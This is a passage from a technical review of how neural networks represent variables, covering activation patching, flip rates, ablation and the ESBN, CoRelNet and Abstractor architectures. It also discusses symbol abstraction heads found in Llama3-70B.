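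When a decoder fails, the result is hard to interpret because a more powerful decoder might succeed. Even a success is less damaging than it looks, as Bernardi and colleagues found with a small artificial network trained to classify handwritten digits from 1 to 8 as odd or even and as large or small. From the last hidden layer, an ordinary decoder could read all 35 ways of splitting the eight digits into two groups of four almost perfectly, but only the two splits the network was trained to report passed the cross-condition test. Oddness and size therefore had abstract codes even though the network still held plenty of information about which digit it had received.

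The reverse check therefore tests strict key stability. A network can fail it and still have a code for the variable that works for every entity.

### Exchanging keys inside a running network

To establish that the network uses what a decoder finds, an experimenter has to change the keys and observe the answer, because none of the measures so far involves the controller. The basic technique is activation patching, which some researchers call an interchange intervention. The experimenter runs the network on one problem and saves an internal vector, then runs it on another problem, replaces the corresponding vector with the saved one, and lets the computation continue.

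If a variable's key stays the same across problems, swapping that variable's key between two problems that differ only in their entities should leave both answers unchanged. Swapping the keys of different variables should change the answer in the way the rule predicts.

Suppose the controller in the example treats a key as "first item" if its first entry is above 1.5. As expected, replacing the first-item key for "wo", (3, 4), with the one for "ga", (3, 0), changes nothing, and replacing it with (0, 4) makes the controller treat the first item as the second.

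Exchanging a single key can reveal instability that exchanging a problem's whole set of keys would miss. One example is the network described earlier, which draws new random keys for each problem and compares them with one another. It would still work if the experimenter replaced all of its keys with another problem's, because the comparisons among them would come out as before. Replacing only one key would break those comparisons.

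Causal mediation analysis uses such replacements to estimate how much of an input's effect on the output passes through one part of a network. In terms of the running example, Yang and colleagues' first prompt is "ga ti ga", then "wo fe", which follows the rule ABA, so the answer is "wo". Their second is "ti ga ga", then "fe wo", which follows ABB, so the answer is again "wo". The third syllable is "ga" in both prompts, but it is A in the first and B in the second. If the experimenter copies the vector at that position from the second prompt into the first, and the vector carries the variable, the network should apply ABB to "wo fe" and answer "fe". A vector that carried only a syllable or a finished answer could not produce "fe", because it is not the answer to either prompt.

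The score measures how far the replacement moves the network towards the predicted answer:

$$s=\big(f^*[\text{fe}]-f^*[\text{wo}]\big)-\big(f[\text{fe}]-f[\text{wo}]\big)$$

Here *f* is the raw score that the network gives each possible next token, and *f*\* is that score after the replacement. If "wo" and "fe" score 5 and 1 before, and 2 and 4 after, *s* is (4 − 2) − (1 − 5) = 6. If they score 4 and 2 after, *s* is 2, although the network still answers "wo". A positive *s* therefore shows an influence that may be too weak to change any answers.

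Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, define the flip rate for networks that receive one complete example of ABA or ABB and then have to finish another. They average the network's vectors at the third syllable of the complete example over 1,000 ABA prompts, and do the same for 1,000 ABB prompts built from the same tokens. On a new ABA prompt, they subtract the ABA average at that position and add the ABB average, at every layer at once. The flip rate is the share of prompts on which the network then gives exactly the answer that ABB requires.

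With the six keys, the average training key is (3, 0.5) for the first item and (0, 0.5) for the second. The exchange turns (3, 4) into (0, 4) and (0, 4) into (3, 4), and the controller's choice changes both times, so the flip rate is 100%. This happens even though "wo" moves the keys a long way, because the method replaces only the part of the vector that differs between variables and leaves the token-specific part in place. A high flip rate is evidence that the difference between two variables' codes is the same for all entities, though the codes themselves may vary from one entity to another.

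Replacement tests whether a vector is enough to change the answer. To test whether the network needs it, researchers use ablation, which means removing part of the network and measuring how much worse the network performs. Removing enough of any network will break it, so Yang and colleagues compared each removal with the removal of parts from the same layers that had the lowest causal mediation scores.

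### Four cases that mislead some of the measures

If every key is identical, say (1, 1), then *W* and the MMD are zero, no decoder can identify the entity, and exchanging keys between entities changes no answers. These results are perfect even though the keys contain no information. The failure appears only in the measures that compare variables, where a decoder identifies the variable no better than chance and exchanging the two variables' keys changes no answers. Keys that are merely very close together cause a similar problem if the experimenter sets the margin of an equivalence test without considering the distance between variables.

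**Variation that the controller ignores.** The controller described above uses only the first entry of a key. Suppose another controller subtracts the second entry and 1 from the first entry, and treats the key as "first item" if the result is above zero. The four training keys give 2, 1, −1 and −2, so this controller also classifies them all correctly. For "wo" in the first place, it gets 3 − 4 − 1 = −2 and wrongly treats it as the second item. Distance, RSA, MMD and decoding give the same results for both networks because the keys are the same. Only an exchange can distinguish the networks. Replacing (3, 4) with (3, 0) changes the second controller's result from −2 to 2, which corrects its mistake.

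The flip rate is less informative here. It is 50% for the second controller, because after the exchange the controller treats "wo" in the first place as the second item. This counts as a flip, even though the controller gave the same answer before the exchange. Li and Webb's definition does not require the network to have been right beforehand, so their measure needs to be read alongside accuracy. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) avoids the problem by running its causal experiments only on examples that the model answers correctly. It also averages the probability of the predicted answer, which captures partial effects that a count of flips would miss.

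Training and test keys can match on two principal components and still differ in the full space. In the earlier triangle example, the places are 10 units apart and the test keys lie 3 units off the plane of the plot, so the distance ratio is 0 in the plot and 0.3 in the full space. A classifier trained to tell training keys from test keys would perform at chance on the plotted points and perfectly on the full vectors.

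Using the labels to choose the dimensions makes the problem worse. *Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) trains a classifier to identify variables in a transformer's vectors, keeps the 30 dimensions with the largest weights, and projects those to two. The variables then form separate clusters, which the paper presents as evidence of a code that does not depend on context. The clusters do show that one can read the variable in many contexts, but the plot cannot show how much the rest of the vector changes with context, because the procedure selects dimensions that separate the variables.

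Simplifying a model's internal vectors can change its behaviour. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained transformers on tasks such as balancing brackets, then simplified their vectors by clustering and by reducing the number of dimensions. The simplified versions matched the originals well on familiar kinds of input but less well on tests of systematic generalisation. In some cases only the original generalised, and in others only the simplified version did. A low-dimensional picture of a model's vectors is therefore least trustworthy for unseen entities.

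Keys that encode only position in the sequence can pass every test above. Webb and colleagues described the ESBN's keys as codes for "first image", "second image" and "third image". In their task, each place in the rule always falls at the same step of the sequence, so a network that only counted steps would write keys that were identical for all entities and different for each place, and exchanging them would change the answer.

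Further analysis of the same problems cannot separate the two, so the experimenter needs different problems. One option is to put an irrelevant item at the start, so that the rule's first item arrives at step 2. A decoder trained on the usual sequences would then label a step-counting key "second item". The network needs some training on sequences that start late, or it may fail for other reasons. The other option is to keep the step fixed and change the variable. Another strength of Yang and colleagues' prompts is that they do this, since the third syllable is A in "ga ti ga" and B in "ti ga ga".

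In Li and Webb's second task, a network reads "Alice friendly Bob tall" and must say which word goes with Alice. They compared this prompt with "Bob tall Alice friendly", which has the same answer, and tested whether copying a vector from one prompt to the other would make the network answer "tall". This test separates the code from the names, but the copied vector could encode either a general label for a pair or just "the earlier pair".

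A code for the answer can be mistaken for a code for a variable. In ABA problems, the item that fills A is always the right answer, so a decoder trained on them may have learned to track either the variable or the answer. Li and Webb tested such decoders on ABB problems, where the right answer is B. On these problems, a decoder should always output the item that fills A if it tracks the variable, and the item that fills B if it tracks the answer.

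### What would support a claim of key stability

The choice of test problems matters as much as the choice of measure. The entities should be new to the network and to any decoder, each entity should fill every variable in some problem, and the variable should vary independently of the step in the sequence and of the right answer. Otherwise, a high score on any of the measures has more than one explanation.

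Given such problems, the two exchanges are the most important tests. The share of answers that survive an exchange between entities should be high, and so should the share that change as predicted after an exchange between variables. Only problems that the network answers correctly should count towards the second share, for the reason the flip rate illustrated. The first share should also include wrong answers, because leaving them out would remove the cases in which an unstable key caused an error. *A Bounded Evaluation Protocol for Representational Systematicity* (2026) uses the failures separately in what it calls a repair test. The test moves the signal from an easy problem into a hard one, as when the key for "ga" corrected the second controller's mistake about "wo". If the answer improves, the key at least helped cause the mistake.

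The protocol also applies its tests to networks whose condition is known in advance, including fully trained networks, the same networks with a connection weakened, and networks trained on scrambled answers or on as few as 64 examples. It classifies a signal as used by the network, only present, or unsupported.

The strict claim, that the key itself is the same whatever fills the variable, requires more than successful exchanges. The distance ratio on the full vectors must also be close to zero, and an equivalence test should show that training and held-out keys differ by less than a margin that is small compared with the distance between variables. If the exchanges succeed but the ratio is large, as with the six keys and the first controller, the evidence supports the weaker claim that the key is constant in the directions the controller uses.

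## Whether stable keys explain the generalisation

Webb and colleagues suggested in 2021 that the ESBN generalises because it can bind a new value to a variable without changing the variable's code. Stable keys alone do not guarantee this generalisation, and they are not always needed for it. The appendix to the 2021 paper includes a network with constant keys that fails on new images, and in 2022 another group built a network that generalises without keys.

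### Constant keys and wrong lookups

The ESBN's first two keys are constant with or without temporal context normalisation, so if constant keys were enough for generalisation, removing normalisation should reduce accuracy only slightly. The table shows the ESBN's accuracy in per cent.

| | Without normalisation, no images withheld | Without normalisation, most images withheld | With normalisation, most images withheld |
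|---|---|---|---|
| Same/different | 50.0 | 50.1 | 100.0 |
| Relational match-to-sample | 86.4 | 51.0 | 95.0 |
| Distribution-of-three | 99.98 | 62.0 | 99.7 |
| Identity rules | 100.0 | 95.2 | 99.2 |

"Most images" means 98 of the 100 in same/different and 95 in the other tasks. The first two rows are weak evidence about generalisation, because without normalisation the network did not reliably learn those tasks even when trained on all the images. Distribution-of-three gives clear evidence, because the network had learned the rule but still got more than a third of the problems wrong when the images were new.

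The likely reason is poor retrieval, since a stored embedding with a large norm can outscore an exact repeat. Suppose the encoder gives "wo" the embedding (1, 1) and "fe" the embedding (3, 3). "Wo" then scores 2 against itself and 6 against "fe". When "wo" comes back at the end of "wo fe wo", softmax puts 98% of the weight on the row for "fe", and the memory returns nearly the same key as for the second place. The controller would receive nearly the same input for "ga ti ti", so it treats an ABA sequence as ABB. Normalising across the three items changes the values in each dimension from 1, 3 and 1 to −0.71, 1.41 and −0.71. "Wo" then scores 1 against itself and −2 against "fe", and the right key gets 95% of the weight.

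The keys in this example are perfectly stable, but the network retrieves a clean key for the wrong place. A plot comparing all the retrieved keys from training with all those from test could miss this failure, because the wrong key falls in a cluster that training keys also occupy. Detecting it would require checking each retrieved key against the place where the matching image first appeared. Webb and colleagues plotted keys only for a network with normalisation, so this account of the failure is an inference from the algorithm and the accuracy figures.

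It also doesn't explain why accuracy without normalisation fell only to 95.2% on identity rules, which uses the same number of training images as distribution-of-three. The published settings imply about 13,500 weight updates for identity rules and about 1,700 for distribution-of-three. The longer training may have taught the encoder to separate images better, but that is a guess.

Carzaniga and colleagues removed normalisation from their version of the ESBN, which has a feedforward controller and uses cosine similarity for lookups. Without normalisation, the model did markedly worse, especially on same/different, but it stayed well above chance and beat the recurrent ESBN on relational match-to-sample and distribution-of-three. They concluded that normalisation is an effective regulariser but "not a necessary enabler" of the network's performance. Cosine similarity ignores the length of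 the embeddings, so their result fits the explanation above, though it is not a clean test because the controller was different too.

The controller can also be the weak point. When Carzaniga and colleagues shrank the recurrent ESBN from about 1.9 million parameters to 300,000, its accuracy dropped significantly. The drop was largest on same/different, where a problem has only two keys and both are constants.

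This counts against constant keys as a complete explanation, but not against the ESBN's design. On distribution-of-three with 95 images withheld, the ESBN still scored 62.0% without normalisation, whereas the best rival network scored 34.8% with normalisation. On identity rules, the scores were 95.2% and 67.1%.

The 2021 claim can be defended if it is read as covering retrieved keys as well as written ones. If the controller receives the same keys and confidence values for new images as for training images, it must give the same answers, so in that sense stable keys are enough. On this reading, the explanation depends as much on how well the network compares images as on how it represents variables.

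### A network with no keys

Kerg and colleagues, in *On Neural Architecture Inductive Biases for Relational Tasks*, wanted to know which parts of the ESBN were responsible for its success. Their Compositional Relational Network (CoRelNet) has no memory, keys or recurrence. It encodes and normalises the images as before, takes the dot product of every embedding with every embedding, and applies softmax to each row of the resulting table:

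$$R_{ij}=\text{softmax}_j(z_i\cdot z_j)$$

A small feedforward network with one hidden layer of 256 units then takes the entries of *R* as its only input and produces the answer. With the toy embeddings "ga" = (2, 0) and "ti" = (0, 2), and leaving out normalisation, the tables for "ga ti ga" and "ga ti ti" are

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.50&0.01&0.50\\0.02&0.96&0.02\\0.50&0.01&0.50\end{pmatrix}\qquad\begin{pmatrix}0.96&0.02&0.02\\0.01&0.50&0.50\\0.01&0.50&0.50\end{pmatrix}$$

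The table for "wo fe wo" is the same as the table for "ga ti ga" if "wo" and "fe" have the same dot products as "ga" and "ti". For a problem with nine images, the table has 81 numbers.

On the four tasks from the 2021 paper, CoRelNet generalised to held-out images better than the ESBN did. The gap was wider on the relational games, in which networks train on one family of shapes and are tested on others. The table shows the percentage accuracy on one of the new families.

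| | CoRelNet | ESBN | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are two objects the same? | 94.7 | 60.9 | 96.3 |
| Are the outer two of three objects in a line the same? | 96.6 | 79.5 | 90.9 |
| Does the top object occur in the bottom row? | 96.2 | 74.3 | 95.9 |
| Does it occur there with two objects that differ from each other? | 92.2 | 63.0 | 75.1 |
| Do two rows follow the same pattern? | 97.7 | 81.1 | 50.3 |
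| Is the darker object to the left? | 99.2 | 49.9 | 96.0 |
| Do two objects share colour, shape, both or neither? | 47.2 | 31.2 | 89.1 |

CoRelNet beat the ESBN on every game, so a network does not need learned key vectors, or a memory to store them, to generalise in this way.

CoRelNet has stable codes for variables built into its architecture, so it doesn't show that a network can do without them. Each number in its table reaches the decision stage through its own fixed set of weights. The entry in the third row and first column always holds the comparison of the third item with the first, whatever the items are. "First item" is a position in the table, which cannot change with the image, whereas the ESBN has to represent it in a vector. One drawback of CoRelNet's design is that the number of items must be fixed in advance.

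### Changing one part at a time

Kerg and colleagues also ran several tests on the ESBN, CoRelNet and a variant of CoRelNet whose decision stage is a small transformer.

The 2021 comparison had no network with a two-column memory whose controller also received the image embeddings. Kerg and colleagues ran a test that bears directly on this gap, giving the decision stage of all three networks the embeddings in addition to its usual input. Average accuracy on held-out images fell, though the drop on distribution-of-three was small. They attribute the lower accuracy to networks using the embeddings to learn facts about the training images that don't help with new ones. But in the ESBN, the decision stage is the recurrent controller, which also writes the keys, so the added embeddings could have made the keys vary with the images. Kerg and colleagues did not examine the keys, so the ESBN's drop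 could come from unstable keys or from a controller that memorised images while its keys stayed stable. CoRelNet has no keys, so only memorisation could explain its drop.

Another test replaced the plain dot product by a learned comparison, in which each of the two embeddings first passes through its own table of weights:

$$s(z,z')=(W_1z)\cdot(W_2z')$$

Generalisation suffered. The learned version becomes the plain dot product if both tables leave their input unchanged, but training did not find that setting, and a small example suggests why. Suppose the training syllables use only the first two entries of an embedding, as in "ga" = (2, 0, 0) and "ti" = (0, 2, 0). Training can adjust the weights until each syllable scores 4 against itself and 0 against the other, but these syllables provide no signal for changing the weight that governs the third entry, which might have started at −0.5.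 A new syllable (0, 0, 2) then scores −2 against itself, which is lower than its score of 0 against "ga". Marcus's copying network has the same fault, but in the rule rather than the comparison.

Kerg and colleagues write that a symmetric dot product always scores identical objects higher than different ones. This is true for embeddings of equal length but not in general, as the raw embeddings (1, 1) and (3, 3) showed. Their networks all used temporal context normalisation, which in practice makes the claim true most of the time.

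If the comparison works for any embeddings that differ, the encoder hardly matters. Kerg and colleagues confirmed this by showing that CoRelNet and the ESBN kept their accuracy on the four tasks with an untrained random encoder, so essentially only the decision stage had to learn.

They then withheld patterns as well as images. In one task with rows of four items, training used only rows with at most two distinct images, and the test used only rows with exactly three. CoRelNet was nearly perfect, and it also solved a version of relational match-to-sample with triplets and unseen patterns. All the networks did worse when training also left out the patterns ABAA and ABAB, but CoRelNet coped when only one of these was missing. Kerg and colleagues suggest that the two patterns are among the basic elements from which all the others can be built. Among rows with at most two distinct images, ABAA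 and ABAB are the only ones in which the third item repeats the first and the second item does not. Without both, the decision stage never has to distinguish "third equals first" from "first, second and third are all equal". It can apply a familiar pattern to any image, but it cannot be relied on to separate two relations that always occurred together in training.

The last test put each character on a coloured background that was irrelevant to the answer. The random encoder now did poorly, because it gives the same character different embeddings on different backgrounds. Even a trained encoder struggled to ignore the colour of unseen characters and often needed a strong penalty on large embeddings. When Kerg and colleagues instead presented each character and then its colour as separate pictures, CoRelNet stayed close to perfect, while the ESBN and the transformer got worse as more characters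 were held out. CoRelNet can learn to ignore certain positions in its table, whereas the ESBN's memory mixes the keys of all stored pictures before the controller receives anything.

The distraction results show a limit on how much stable keys could help. A network that treats two pictures of the same character as different will retrieve the wrong variable, however stable its code for that variable is.

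### The relational bottleneck

In their 2023 review, Webb and colleagues treat the ESBN and CoRelNet as two cases of one principle, the relational bottleneck. They define it as any mechanism that lets only relations between objects pass from perception to the part of the system that reasons. The formal version starts from a set of objects and a function *r* that takes two objects and returns the relation between them:

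$$X=(x_1,\dots,x_N),\qquad R=\{r(x_i,x_j)\}_{i\neq j}$$

A task with correct answer *Y* is relational if, for some choice of *r*, the relations *R* give as much information about the answer as the objects *X* do, or *I*(*R*; *Y*) = *I*(*X*; *Y*). Here *I* is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. In identity rules, *r* can be "same" or "different", because which images match determines the answer. A network with a relational bottleneck can learn only functions of *R*. This set is much smaller than the functions of *X* and excludes every solution tied to particular images.

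Each ESBN lookup computes part of one row of CoRelNet's table. CoRelNet passes the row on unchanged, while the ESBN uses it to mix keys, and the controller has to infer from the mixture which stored images matched. The keys label the rows of memory so that the controller can tell one match from another. Webb and colleagues add that CoRelNet is easier to train because the error signal reaches all the comparisons in one step, whereas in the ESBN it must pass back through the whole sequence and weakens on the way.

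The ESBN's controller depends on the images only through their similarities, so it writes the same keys whenever the similarities are the same. Key stability is thus a consequence of this bottleneck. CoRelNet has the bottleneck without the keys, and generalises at least as well on these tasks. The simpler explanation of the ESBN's success is therefore that the controller receives no information about individual images and that the comparisons work for new images. The review includes both ideas, since it also describes the constancy of the ESBN's role codes as a critical feature of symbolic processing.

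Strictly speaking, neither network passes on only relations. The diagonal of CoRelNet's table compares each image with itself, so each score there depends on the length of a single embedding. The formal definition excludes these entries. The diagonal entries may explain how CoRelNet scored 99.2% on the game about the darker object. A dot product is the same in either order, so it cannot by itself represent which of two objects is darker.

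### The Abstractor

Altabaa, Webb and colleagues (2023), in *Abstractors and Relational Cross-Attention*, built the bottleneck into a transformer. In ordinary attention, the attention values come from the items themselves, so the output mixes information about how the items are related with information about what they are. The Abstractor keeps the queries and attention keys, but replaces each attention value by a vector *s<sub>j</sub>* that identifies item *j* without describing it:

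$$A_i=\sum_j \sigma(q_i\cdot k_j)\,s_j$$

The function σ can be softmax or something simpler. Altabaa and colleagues call the vectors *s<sub>j</sub>* symbols, by analogy with the letter *x* in an equation. In the simplest version there is one symbol for each place in the sequence, either learned or fixed in advance. Such a symbol plays the same role as the ESBN's key, and by construction it is exactly the same for every entity. If the toy embeddings are used as both queries and attention keys and σ is softmax, the third item of "ga ti ga" and the third item of "wo fe wo" each get about half of the symbol for the first place and half of the symbol for the third.

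Because queries and attention keys come from separate weights, the Abstractor can represent relations that depend on order. Altabaa and colleagues generated 64 random vectors, put them in an arbitrary order, and trained networks on half of the 4,096 possible pairs to say which vector came first. The Abstractor learned the relation, and so did a version of CoRelNet with a learned comparison, but the standard CoRelNet, which uses a plain dot product, could not. Kerg and colleagues had found that the learned comparison did harm when the relation was sameness. The two results are compatible, because a plain dot product helps a network generalise to new entities but cannot represent which of two things comes first. The order test used new pairs of familiar vectors, since nothing in an unseen random vector would indicate its place in an arbitrary order.

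The most informative experiment on this question was a sorting task, in which the network received ten objects from a set of 48 and had to output their positions in sorted order. Altabaa and colleagues compared the Abstractor with a standard transformer and with a version of the Abstractor that differed only in taking its attention values from the objects. The Abstractor needed far fewer training examples than either. Pretraining on a related sorting task with a partly different order sped up the Abstractor's learning of the original task but not the transformer's.

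This is good evidence that replacing the attention values with symbols speeds up learning. It is weaker evidence about unseen entities, because the training and test sequences draw on the same 48 objects. It also does not isolate the effect of key stability, because the swap both makes the codes for places constant and removes the objects' features from what the network passes on.

### What strict separation costs

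On the colour/shape game, the transformer scored 89.1%, the Neural Turing Machine 88.0%, CoRelNet 47.2% and the ESBN 31.2%. There are four possible answers, so chance is 25%.

CoRelNet's low score is about what one would expect from a network that computes a single similarity per pair of objects. The game requires two independent comparisons, one of colour and one of shape. If the four answers are equally common, a network that had learned only one comparison would score 50%. So would a network that recognised pairs identical in both respects and guessed among the other three answers. One number could separate all four cases by taking four different levels, but those levels would have to stay the same for unfamiliar shapes. The game is still relational by the formal definition, since the answer depends only on whether the colours match and whether the shapes match. CoRelNet's bottleneck was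 too narrow for these two relations.

The Abstractor computes several relations for each pair of objects, one per attention head. Altabaa and colleagues tested it on the card game SET, in which three cards form a set if each of colour, number, pattern and shape is either the same on all three cards or different on all three. The Abstractor clearly beat CoRelNet at classifying triplets of card images. It also needed not many more examples than a network that was given the correct same/different judgements as twelve bits, and that network does about as well as any network could.

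Other tasks can't be solved from relations alone because they need information about the items themselves. For example, knowing which characters match is not enough to solve 5z + 2 = 9. For such problems, Altabaa and colleagues added an Abstractor to a transformer and let the output stage use both. On five kinds of school mathematics, including solving equations and expanding polynomials, the combined network predicted the characters of the answer more accurately during training than a transformer with about as many parameters. The best version relaxed the separation further by using some of each item's features to choose its symbol, so a symbol could stand for a kind of item as well as a place.

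These gains appear to conflict with Kerg and colleagues' finding that added embeddings do harm, probably because the tasks and data differ. A network trained on sameness problems with five images benefits from ignoring what the images are, while one trained on two million mathematics problems has enough data to learn when the characters matter. The mathematics test also did not involve held-out entities. In 2021, Webb and colleagues had already suggested that a training penalty could encourage the division between the two streams instead of enforcing it. The 2023 review recommends a more graded bottleneck, partly because human reasoning also mixes abstract structure with concrete content.

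### Chains of bindings

Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, accept that the ESBN binds variables to new entities but object that the evidence covers a narrow range of problems. In all four tasks, the items that matter appear together in one problem. None of them requires the network to find a value, bind it to an intermediate variable and then use it to find something else. Their example is the rule for grandparents:

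$$\text{Parent}(X,Y)\wedge\text{Parent}(Y,Z)\Rightarrow\text{Grandparent}(X,Z)$$

To find Alice's grandchild, a system has to look up Alice's child, Bob, and then look up Bob's child. The 2021 ESBN could not do the second step this way because it never fetches an image from its key, so it cannot use what it found for the next lookup. The 2020 version could fetch images, though Sinha and colleagues did not use it for chains.

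The objection is right about the tasks but weaker against the bottleneck itself. If a problem always shows two facts, "Alice, Bob" and "Bob, Charlie", in fixed places, then whether Alice is Charlie's grandparent depends on whether the second and third names match, which is one entry in CoRelNet's table. The problem becomes harder when there are many facts in no particular order, or when the number of steps varies. Webb and colleagues propose stacking one bottleneck on another so that the network can compute relations between relations, but the experiments described here do not test chained lookups over an open set of facts.

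Rocha and colleagues explain the ESBN's success by a rule that a computed quantity inherits the limits of every fitted component on its path and no others. In their account, the ESBN's indirection keeps the embeddings of entities off the controller's path. This is a useful way to think about the network, but the encoder does lie on the path to the answer, because the lookup weights come from dot products between embeddings. By their own rule, the ESBN should therefore inherit the encoder's limits, and the fall to 62.0% without normalisation looks like an example of this.

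They also write that if one removes the indirection, "the capability goes with it". CoRelNet is a counterexample, at least for these tasks, because it retrieves nothing and generalises better than the ESBN.

### Supplied codes and learned keys

If keys work like arbitrary labels, a network should do as well with keys a designer supplies as with keys it learns. Carzaniga and colleagues come closest to testing this, but they did not compare supplied keys with learned ones. They supplied only the vectors that mark each step, and their feedforward controller still learned to produce the keys the network wrote.

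Three sets of step vectors did about equally well: random vectors, the position code of the original transformer, and vectors spaced evenly so that neighbouring steps had similar codes. The random vectors were ahead in the hardest regimes and the evenly spaced ones slightly ahead overall. The network failed on identity rules without step vectors, so that task does seem to need some consistent information about place, which can come from a recurrent controller, an added code or, in CoRelNet, a position in a table.

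Accuracy varied even when the codes stayed the same. With the same evenly spaced vectors, changing the controller's activation function from a sine to the more usual rectified linear unit (ReLU), which turns negative numbers into zero, lowered accuracy by about nine percentage points on identity rules with 95 images withheld. The way the controller uses a stable code also has to generalise.

### Experiments that would separate the explanations

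The network without normalisation offers a cheap test of the retrieval account, because it needs no further training. For each held-out problem in distribution-of-three, an experimenter could find a training problem with the same arrangement of repeats and copy its softmax weights into the held-out problem, leaving the confidence values as they are. If accuracy rose from 62% to nearly 100%, muddled lookups were the cause. If it stayed low, the controller was probably reacting to unfamiliar confidence values. (Copying the confidence values as well would prove nothing, since the controller would then receive exactly the inputs it had in training.)

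Separating the effects of key stability and the bottleneck requires new networks, because in the ESBN one produces the other. An experimenter would have to disrupt each while keeping the other intact, with normalisation on so that lookups stay accurate.

One network would use keys that the designer fixes for all problems, but its controller would also receive the image embeddings, so it would have perfectly stable keys and no bottleneck. The other would draw a new random key for each place in every problem and show it to the controller as the memory stores it. Random keys carry no information about the images, so the bottleneck would be intact, but the keys would be completely unstable. If stability explains the generalisation, only the network with fixed keys should generalise to held-out images. If the bottleneck explains it, only the network with random keys should. If both networks fail,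 generalisation from so few images needs both stable keys and the bottleneck.

A failure to generalise by the random-key network would be evidence only if it had first learned its training problems, since its controller has to compare keys and may be bad at that. Identity rules is the better task for the experiment because a test of stable keys should require the keys to differ, and networks can solve distribution-of-three with the same key for the first two images.

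## Variable codes found inside trained language models

Large language models lack the two features that protect the ESBN's keys: a separate column of memory for variables, and a barrier that keeps tokens (words or pieces of words) away from the parts that apply a rule. A transformer holds one vector for each token, and every layer adds its results to that vector. This running total, the residual stream, mixes the token's identity, its position and what earlier layers have computed about it. If such a model has a stable code for "first item", training must have produced it.

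### Three kinds of attention head in Llama3-70B

Yang and colleagues searched for such codes in Llama3-70B, an open model Meta released in 2024. Each prompt contained two complete examples of ABA or ABB and a third without its last item. With the syllables of the running example, a prompt might be "ga ti ga", "li na li", "wo fe", and the right continuation is "wo". The real prompts used random English tokens, and no two examples in a prompt shared a token, so the model could not find the answer from learned associations between particular words. It got 95% of 2,000 prompts right. The tokens were not strictly held-out entities, since the model had presumably seen them all in training and only their arrangement was new.

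Yang and colleagues propose that the model solves the task in three steps, each performed by a different set of attention heads. A head is one of the many lookups that a transformer layer runs in parallel, each with its own queries, attention keys and attention values.

Symbol abstraction heads work in the early layers. At the third syllable of "ga ti ga", the query for "ga" matches the attention key of the first "ga". According to Yang and colleagues, the attention value then describes the syllable's place within its example, rather than the syllable itself, as it would in a head that copies words. The vector for the third syllable therefore receives something like "first place", as it would for any other ABA example. The ESBN does much the same when a repeated image retrieves the key for the first place, and the Abstractor has this behaviour built in.

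Symbolic induction heads, in the middle layers, attend from the end of the prompt to the last item of each complete example and use the codes stored there to predict the next variable. An ordinary induction head searches for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. This does not work when "wo" and "fe" have not appeared earlier in the prompt.

In the later layers, retrieval heads use the predicted variable to find the item bound to it in the unfinished example, then copy that item to the output. The 2021 ESBN lacked this lookup from variable to value.

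The main evidence comes from copying vectors between paired prompts. In the pair described earlier, the ABA prompt "ga ti ga", "wo fe" and the ABB prompt "ti ga ga", "fe wo" both have the answer "wo", but the "ga" in third place is A in the first prompt and B in the second. Copying vectors from the ABB prompt into the ABA prompt moved the model towards "fe" in the early layers, mostly at the last item of each complete example, and in the middle layers, at the end of the prompt. Symbol abstraction heads should act at the first of these locations and symbolic induction heads at the second.

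A different pair of prompts isolates the retrieval heads. The prompts "ga ti ga, wo fe" and "ga ti ga, fe wo" follow the same rule, so the next variable is A in both, but the answers are "wo" and "fe". Only a vector that carries the syllable itself can change one answer to the other, and this effect appeared in later layers at the end of the prompt.

Yang and colleagues then scored every head separately and found that relatively few had much effect. The three kinds of head overlapped little. As expected, the symbol abstraction heads attended from the third item to the first in complete ABA examples, and to the second in ABB examples. This pattern was sharper in the second example than in the first.

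To test whether the model needs these heads, the researchers removed them in order of their scores. The probability of the right answer fell quickly to zero for each of the three kinds. Removing low-scoring heads from the same layers had the same effect only once almost all the heads in the model were gone. The copying and removal experiments used only 20 prompts each, but the contrast is too large for that to matter much.

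The experiments do not establish whether the code at the third item represents the variable A or the rule ABA, because the two always occur together there. Adding a rule such as ABBA would separate them. ABBA also ends in A, so a code for the variable at its last item should resemble the one from ABA prompts, whereas a code for the rule should differ.

### The codes keep a trace of the token

The similarity analysis by Yang and colleagues gives the most direct evidence on stability. They arranged each of 40 token sets into four prompts and compared the heads' outputs across prompts. The outputs of the symbol abstraction heads at the third item, and of the symbolic induction heads at the end of the prompt, were similar mainly when the variable was the same. Both also showed weaker similarity between prompts with the same token in a different role. The retrieval heads' outputs depended on the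 token, as expected if these heads fetch it.

A toy example shows how to interpret a faint band. Suppose a head's output is a place vector of length 1 plus a token vector of length 0.3, and that different places and different tokens have vectors at right angles. The cosine similarity of two outputs with the same place and different tokens is

$$\frac{1}{1+0.3^2}\approx 0.92$$

and with the same token but different places it is 0.3²/(1 + 0.3²), or about 0.08. The matrix would look almost purely abstract, although the token's part of the output is nearly a third as long as the place's part. A faint band can therefore hide a sizeable trace, and the strict claim that the code is the same whatever fills the variable fails.

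A trace of a token's identity could remain because an ordinary transformer, unlike the Abstractor, computes its attention values from the tokens' own vectors. Its learned weights therefore have to filter out the identity, and training pushes them to do so only as far as the remaining trace causes errors.

It is unknown whether the trace causes errors. Yang and colleagues ran the copying experiments only on prompts that the model had answered correctly. This excludes the 5% it got wrong, where an unstable code could have caused errors in the later heads. One could test this by measuring the trace separately on right and wrong answers, or by subtracting the token's part from the code and checking whether any wrong answers become right.

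### Content effects

Yang and colleagues suggest that the trace might explain content effects, in which an argument's subject matter affects how well someone reasons about its form. People are more likely to accept an invalid argument when they already believe its conclusion, as in "All flowers need water. Roses need water. So roses are flowers." The conclusion is true but does not follow from the premises, since cats also need water and are not flowers. Researchers have reported similar effects in language models. If the code for a variable carries some information about what fills it, reasoning that uses that code might depend on the content too.

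*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) later measured such an effect inside models. It found that the internal directions representing an argument's validity and its plausibility were strongly aligned, and that the degree of alignment predicted how much a model confused the two. Adding a plausibility vector changed judgements of validity, and vice versa. Separating the two directions reduced the bias and improved accuracy without changing the model's weights.

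The mechanism resembles the leak between similar keys that Smolensky described. Suppose a model represents validity along (1, 0) and plausibility along (0.6, 0.8), and judges an argument valid if the first entry of its vector is above zero. An invalid argument (−1 for validity) with a very plausible conclusion (+2 for plausibility) gets the vector

$$-1\,(1,0)+2\,(0.6,0.8)=(0.2,\,1.6)$$

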